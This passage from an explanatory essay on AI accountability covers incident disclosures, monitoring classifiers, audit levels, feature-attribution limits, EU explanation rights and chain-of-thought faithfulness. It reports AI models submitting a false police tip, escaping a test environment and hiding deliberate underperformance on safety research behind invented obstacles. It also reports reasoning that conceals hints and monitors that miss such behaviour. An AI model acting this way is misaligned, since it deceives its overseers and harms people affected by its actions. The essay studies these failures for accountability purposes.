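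Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the transcripts. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Its researchers later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. In September they concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. This was a failure of L4 rather than of the log, because Anthropic's staff had the relevant records all along and misjudged them.

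### The false police tip

The next disclosure concerned less serious behaviour but illustrates the problem of timing more simply. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on thinking up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

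At least two organisations had evidence of the false tip. Anthropic had records of the test, and the police website had stored the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, and that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so the spam label prevented harm, and the records only helped explain the incident afterwards.

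Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to the article, Anthropic's instructions for the test forbade the model to create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer checking the run against those instructions might have passed it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

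### Reading while the system runs

Some companies now try to satisfy L3 by having software read the record as the system produces it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

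OpenAI has had at least one success of this kind. On 20 September, one of its internal research models escaped its test environment. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and the run ended in under three hours (*Last Week in AI #345*, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still searching petabytes of older agent logs for past incidents.

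Automatic blocking makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one stops a sound run. In the earlier example, a classifier with the same error rates as the reviewer would stop 49,950 sound runs a month to stop 800 faulty ones. A company that finds this intolerable can make the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then miss more faults.

Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the incidents it had already found. The live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A different set that reviews transcripts after a run would have missed the most serious incident. These results are encouraging for live blocking, but a developer can run such a test only on faults it already knows about.

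### A fault that no single record reveals

Some faults are hard to spot even when someone reads the log promptly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this underperformance.

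At these percentages, the model would leave about 90 of 100 items of safety research unfinished, compared with 84 under the other description. Only about 6 of the 90 failures, or one in fifteen, are due to the framing. A reviewer looking at one failed attempt has little reason to suspect anything, because the model fails at most of these tasks anyway. The evidence is the difference between two groups of runs, which the researchers could measure only by designing a comparison.

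OpenAI did not learn the exact cause from the comparison. The gap grew during the part of training that rewards desirable outputs, and it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so on that view the model's fault was hiding its reluctance.

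Experts who know that something may be wrong also struggle to find it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors with full records of research projects did not distinguish sabotaged projects from honest ones significantly better than chance.

### Four levels of assurance

In all these cases the developer held the records, and outsiders saw them only by invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Independent experts would examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The paper argues that publishing more information cannot replace such audits, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

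The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor's ability to detect problems depends on the level.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mainly covers a particular system | Faults that appear in the tests and documents available | Problems in anything the company leaves out |
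| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of the company | Claims that internal records contradict; risks from models used only inside the company | Records that the company has falsified or hidden |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across systems, processes and risks | Discrepancies that a less thorough audit would overlook | Deception careful enough to survive the checks |
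| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Any deception large enough to matter to the findings | Faults that neither the company nor the auditor recognises |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier model developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even AAL-4 would mostly protect against a dishonest company, and it would not have helped Anthropic's staff in July, who were misreading their own transcripts.

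METR's work at OpenAI examined one incident in great depth, but it still depended on the company, as work at the lower levels does. OpenAI selected the transcripts with keyword searches and attested that it had not redacted them. METR could not send its own questions to the main model involved. The first set contained only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied most of the rest after METR pointed out what its draft report was missing, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

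The agreed scope also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR has argued elsewhere that a full investigation should cover the causes of such behaviour. The Decoder lists some of the questions for such an investigation, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that the work could take weeks or months.

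### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has since offered outsiders more time and freedom. Its agreement with METR on the four cybersecurity incidents runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. In October 2026, Anthropic also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

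The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Dmytro Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), an article in Ukrainian. The company can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

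METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the October announcement describes. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

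SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners.

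Some evidence supports METR's independence. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

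These disagreements suggest that social ties have not silenced METR. The complaint about authority still stands, since Anthropic could end the access. The complaint about staffing is also reasonable, since there are only six people for hundreds of millions of transcripts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

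Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between a company and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. None of these protections would give an auditor the legal power to enter a company that refuses access, a power only a government can grant.

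### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. At OpenAI, METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data, which they could not have learned from the transcripts alone.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

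The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality, and it can also use confidentiality to control what an auditor hears. In either case, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell auditors less. An agreement that states in advance what staff may share, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, reduces that uncertainty.

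### What public disclosure can do

Most people never see a company's logs or speak to its auditors, so they know only what the company publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including about their training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had added criteria and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures only disclosure, so a developer with an unsafe model could score well by describing it in detail.

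Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more basic objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argued that seeing inside a system does not by itself give anyone the power to change it, and that disclosure achieves little if the people it exposes don't have to respond. In the case of the false tip, for example, the police could complain about the delay once Anthropic had told them what happened, but Anthropic decided what to do about its tests.

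The usual reply is that disclosure helps institutions that already have power. Courts, regulators, insurers and large customers can all penalize a company, but they need evidence to do so. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Published findings about what the agents did and when give both sides in such a case firmer evidence. Such cases may also deter other companies.

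The prospect of being sued can also make companies more secretive. METR admitted that, while writing about the Hugging Face incident, it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, without excusing the companies themselves. A legal duty to report serious incidents, such as the one in California's SB 53, means that the companies it covers cannot lawfully keep those incidents secret by declining to invite investigators.

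## Explanations of single decisions and whether they are true

A log can show that a bank's model rejected a loan application, and an audit can show whether the bank followed its own policy. The applicant usually wants to know why they were rejected. For an explanation to protect them, the system must be able to give a reason (E1), the reason must be what actually produced the decision (E2), people must understand it (E3), and a bad reason must be recognizable as bad (E4).

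E1 is the easiest to satisfy. Researchers have developed many feature attribution methods, which score how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. A feature can be an applicant's income, a pixel in an X-ray or a word in a request to a chatbot. Software can calculate these scores for almost any model, but it is harder to determine whether they are true.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

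A faithful explanation describes what actually led to the decision, while a plausible one only has to sound convincing. For example, "Your income is too low" may be a plausible explanation for a rejection that was actually based on the applicant's postcode.

Developers often display the scores for an image as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are the ones that supposedly mattered most. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an edge detector, which only traces outlines, can produce a map that looks coherent but has nothing to do with the model's decision. Such a map can be convincing because most people would expect a dog classifier to use the dog's outline.

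Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this worry in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They first replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, either in every layer or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They then compared maps from a model trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

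Some methods gave similar maps either way. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among them. A developer who used such a map to find out why a model made mistakes would learn very little about the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated this result by finding that it depends on the images and the task. The paper used images containing several objects and trained each model to label only one of them, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

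### How Shapley values divide up an output

SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, divides a model's output among its input features. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners.

Let F be the set of all p features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is

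φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{j} of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in output when feature j joins the features already in S. The factor before it averages these changes over every order in which the features could join.

A model needs a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in values for the features that are not in S. It can take them from a baseline, a reference input chosen in advance. For example, a bank might approve a loan only if the applicant has a job (x₁ = 1) and no unpaid debts (x₂ = 1), so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂. An applicant who meets both conditions gets f(1, 1) = 1. The table shows v(S) for two baselines.

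| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| x₁ only | f(1, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| x₂ only | f(0, 1) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | f(1, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 1 |

With two features, the formula for x₁ becomes

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

With baseline (0, 0), φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, and by symmetry φ₂ = 0.5. With baseline (1, 0), φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same, but the job gets half the credit in one explanation and none in the other.

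Both explanations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. Compared with someone who has debts and no job, the applicant benefits equally from having a job and having no debts. Compared with an employed person who has debts, the applicant differs only in having none. The model does not determine which comparison to make, so whoever sets up the software has to choose.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains why the formula is still attractive. Once the value function v and the baseline prediction are fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that they add up to the difference between the output and the baseline prediction. But an exact calculation covers all 2ᵖ combinations of p features, which is more than a billion for 30 features,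 so practical tools usually estimate the scores.

### Why the choice cannot be avoided

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that dividing a model's whole output among its features, without a baseline, leads to a contradiction. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects the output, so every feature should score 0. But the scores should also add up to 5.

Tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an attribution. The choice matters in the same way for Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline disagreed about the sign of most features' scores.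 Because different baselines answer different questions, the paper does not count this as a failure as long as whoever reports the scores states the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only correct one.

Correlated features require another choice. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and a second feature x₂ always has the same value as x₁ in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. When only x₂ is known, the software can fill in x₁ without regard to x₂, or it can infer x₁ from x₂. For an input of (1, 1), the first approach gives scores of 0.5 and 0, and the second gives 0.25 and 0.25. The second approach gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. With that approach, a loan officer could see a high score for postcode when the model used only income, or half the score for postcode when the model used only postcode.

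Correlation also makes rankings unstable. If income and postcode carry nearly the same information, a bank can train two equally accurate models, one of which relies more on income and the other on postcode. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking in this situation can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. It proposes averaging the scores over many models, which means no longer ranking the correlated features against each other. Averaging is sensible for studying which features matter in general, but less useful to an applicant rejected by one particular model.

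Some researchers are trying to fix the scores instead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the usual SHAP scores flawed and describes corrected ones that use a different value function.

### What the scores reveal about a change

People often read a feature's score as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. A rejected applicant who sees a large negative score for income may conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a random guess. Their theorem has three main conditions:

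- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline: Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- **A rich enough class of models.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave in a chosen way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

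SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood of the input, as it usually does in practice.

An example with a single feature shows how the proof works. Let x be monthly income in thousands of euros, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant who earns 5. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 5, and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 4 and then falls, reaching 1 at x = 5. Completeness gives income the score f(5) − f(0) = 1 in both models. A pay rise would help the applicant under model A but hurt them under model B, so we can't tell from the score which effect it would have.

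For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the class is rich enough. One can fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, then adjust it far away until the score has any desired value. Any rule that uses the score to decide between two behaviours therefore satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule is guaranteed to recognise each of the two behaviours. The guarantee is no better than a coin toss, which would recognise each behaviour half the time.

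This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce models like B. The researchers therefore tested ordinary neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked how well the scores predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based only on small changes around the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

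Despite the theorem, the scores still divide up the difference from the baseline as the formula specifies, and for a linear model they show its behaviour exactly. But they don't support some conclusions that people draw from them. In one study of cancer drug trials that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results, although even a score of zero does not generally imply this.

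*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from requiring one score per feature.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then answering it by running the model. To find out whether a postcode affected a decision, the bank can submit the same application with other postcodes and see whether the result changes. This test needs no baseline and no theory of how to divide responsibility for the result among the inputs.

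The number of runs needed depends on the question. In the researchers' example, an X-ray might carry a watermark in ten pixels, and the model's output cannot change too abruptly. If a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect it with more than 90% probability, and the test never gives a false positive. In the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so nobody could test every combination of words in a long document this way.

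A direct test faithfully shows only how the model's output responds to the change being tested. If the model uses the applicant's shopping habits as a substitute for their postcode, changing the postcode alone will have no effect. Changing one feature can also create an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for that person may mean little.

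### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on this kind of explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so the original would be unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which. She recommends models that are interpretable from the start, such as short lists of rules or points systems.

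Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She reports that the difference is often small or absent for tables of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the list uses sex and object to it, so E2 and E4 are much easier to satisfy.

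This is a strong argument against using an opaque model to score loans. It does not help much with general language tasks, because nobody has built an interpretable model that can summarise a contract or answer questions on any subject as well as a large language model can. The closest are the sparse models that OpenAI's researchers analysed, which are hard to scale up.

A bank could combine the two by having a language model extract facts from an applicant's letter, then applying a short list of rules to make the decision. Staff could check the facts against the letter and read the rules, but if the model misread a sentence, they would not know why. Asking the model for a written explanation raises separate problems.

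### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation does not necessarily help the person who reads it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits.

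A stricter test compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies this way. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the pair did worse than its better member alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the data are also compatible with no benefit. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions that gave people the correct answers, and none experimentally varied whether people received them, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

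If feedback matters, lending is a difficult case, because a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow an AI's correct advice and override its incorrect advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The most important result for E4 is how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people notice mistakes, which they would have to do to work as a safeguard.

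Some evidence about experts is more encouraging. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which specialists could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. When specialists received explanations of how the AI generally made predictions, they judged their own ability better and delegated more often and more effectively. Because these explanations covered only the AI's overall logic, the experiments provide little evidence about explanations of single decisions.

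### The right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The main ruling on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and relied on trade secrecy to withhold more.

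The information it did provide included a score showing that CK had very good credit. This was hard to reconcile with the refusal, and the Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts. A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation.

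The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must be given even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

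National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to explanations that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act goes further in one respect by also covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, such as a bank or employer, must provide these explanations. The right applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, when the decision has significant effects that the person considers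 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The postponement to December 2027 applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the general starting date is 2 August 2026 under the amended wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

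### Whether a legal explanation has to be faithful

The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation under the GDPR must be true. A company that invents a reason for a refusal has not described the procedure it applied, even if its explanation is clear. If the Vienna court found that the result Dun & Bradstreet had communicated to CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, the Court also required the company to explain the difference.

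But the Court did not prescribe a way to test whether an explanation is faithful, or require that the person be able to test it without help. A bank could send an applicant a chart of correctly calculated SHAP scores that it believed was informative, and the applicant might still wrongly conclude that a higher income would have changed the decision. It is uncertain whether a court would consider the chart adequate.

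Article 86 is less clear about what an explanation must cover. A deployer could describe the main elements of a decision by saying that the system gave a low score and a member of staff rejected the application after reading it. This may describe the procedure accurately but not explain what produced the score. A court could decide that an explanation is not "meaningful" unless it covers that too, but the article does not say so.

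The Vienna court worried that if people could not verify what they were told, any company could give them incorrect information. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations to hide what the model relies on. The score CK received contradicted the decision, but most applicants given a false explanation would have nothing to compare it with.

The Court suggested explaining a decision by saying how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is easier to verify than a set of scores. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan had they earned €300 more a month, a regulator can add €300 to the income in the application and run the model again. But the regulator needs the original application and the same version of the model, which the bank may already have replaced.

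## Written reasoning as an explanation of what a language model does

A bank that assessed loan applications with a language model would not need SHAP to explain a decision, because the model's chain of thought would contain reasons in ordinary language. These reasons satisfy E1, and they are easier to understand than a chart of scores, which helps with E3. The difficult premise is E2, that the stated reason produced the decision.

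One advantage of written reasoning over attribution scores is that it can be part of the process it describes. A model processes its own earlier text while working towards an answer, whereas software calculates the scores separately.

### Why a model needs the text

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, information passes through the network's layers in order, and a later layer's results cannot return to an earlier one. Only the finished token goes back in at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory.

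Suppose a task has 500 steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and a network has 100 layers that can each do one step. The network can do at most 100 steps without writing anything down. To finish the task, it has to write out intermediate results at least four times, and a reader can look at them.

Readers may not understand a model's written reasoning, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings. In practice, models learn from human writing and tend to use words much as people do. A more serious problem is that the text may contain only part of the reasoning. Even on a hard task, the written part could look harmless while the part that matters stays inside the network.

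Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in text (necessity) from its tendency to do so (propensity). On easier tasks, a model doesn't need the text but may still write it because training gave it that tendency. Written reasoning is stronger evidence when the model needs it, because the model would fail at the task without it.

### Why the text can mislead

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. If writing down an intermediate result makes a correct answer more likely, training reinforces doing so. But if a model picks option C because the question mentions that an expert favours C, writing down that reason earns no extra reward, because it does not make the answer any more correct. The training procedure never compares the text with the computation inside the network.

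Researchers usually test for this with a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint changed the answer and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = (changed answers where the text acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that the hint changed)

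Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues in problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the cues systematically changed the models' answers and that the written explanations never mentioned them.

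Those models lacked the special training in long reasoning that later models received. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that had this training, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not a sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

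Chen and colleagues also studied models that were rewarded during training for following hints. The models came to rely on the hints more, but they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is worse for E4, the idea that a bad reason would show, than the other results are, because a developer would most want to see a shortcut that training had made habitual.

### How much the numbers depend on the test

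Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, which took 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers. Another language model classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and by this measure the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size.

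| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

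DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its score in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have since updated the model.

The result also depends on the method of counting. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. By that count, the reasoning acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time, instead of 53.9%. A model can write that a professor favours C, then present an argument from chemistry as its reason for choosing C. Such reasoning contains the key phrases but could still mislead a reader about what decided the answer.

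Some of the switches may be coincidences. If a small change to a question can change a model's answer, the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance, and the model's reasoning is then correct not to cite the hint as the cause. Such coincidences could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed fewer answers than the other four hints.

For these reasons, a single percentage is weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general. But even the best of the 12 models failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten, and readers can't tell from the text which cases those are.

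Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't mention a hint the model was given. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways this might happen, including a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Each step might look reasonable and contribute to the answer, but the model would have written different steps without the hint. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and compare the answers it reaches.

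### Who gets to read the reasoning

The final answer is usually less informative than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words that refer to the hint. Only the reasoning contained such words in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A loan applicant who receives only the model's answer would therefore miss much of what a reviewer with the full reasoning could see.

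Outsiders often cannot get the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed providers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's settings vary by model, and some of its most capable models omit the reasoning by default. Providers have reasons to withhold the full text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

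A summary of a model's reasoning may be much less useful than the full reasoning for catching misbehaviour. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI monitors tried to catch agents that were secretly working on a second task. Seeing GPT-5's reasoning raised the share they caught by more than 50 percentage points. Seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning helped much less, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it. But the monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

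### Catching misbehaviour without a full explanation

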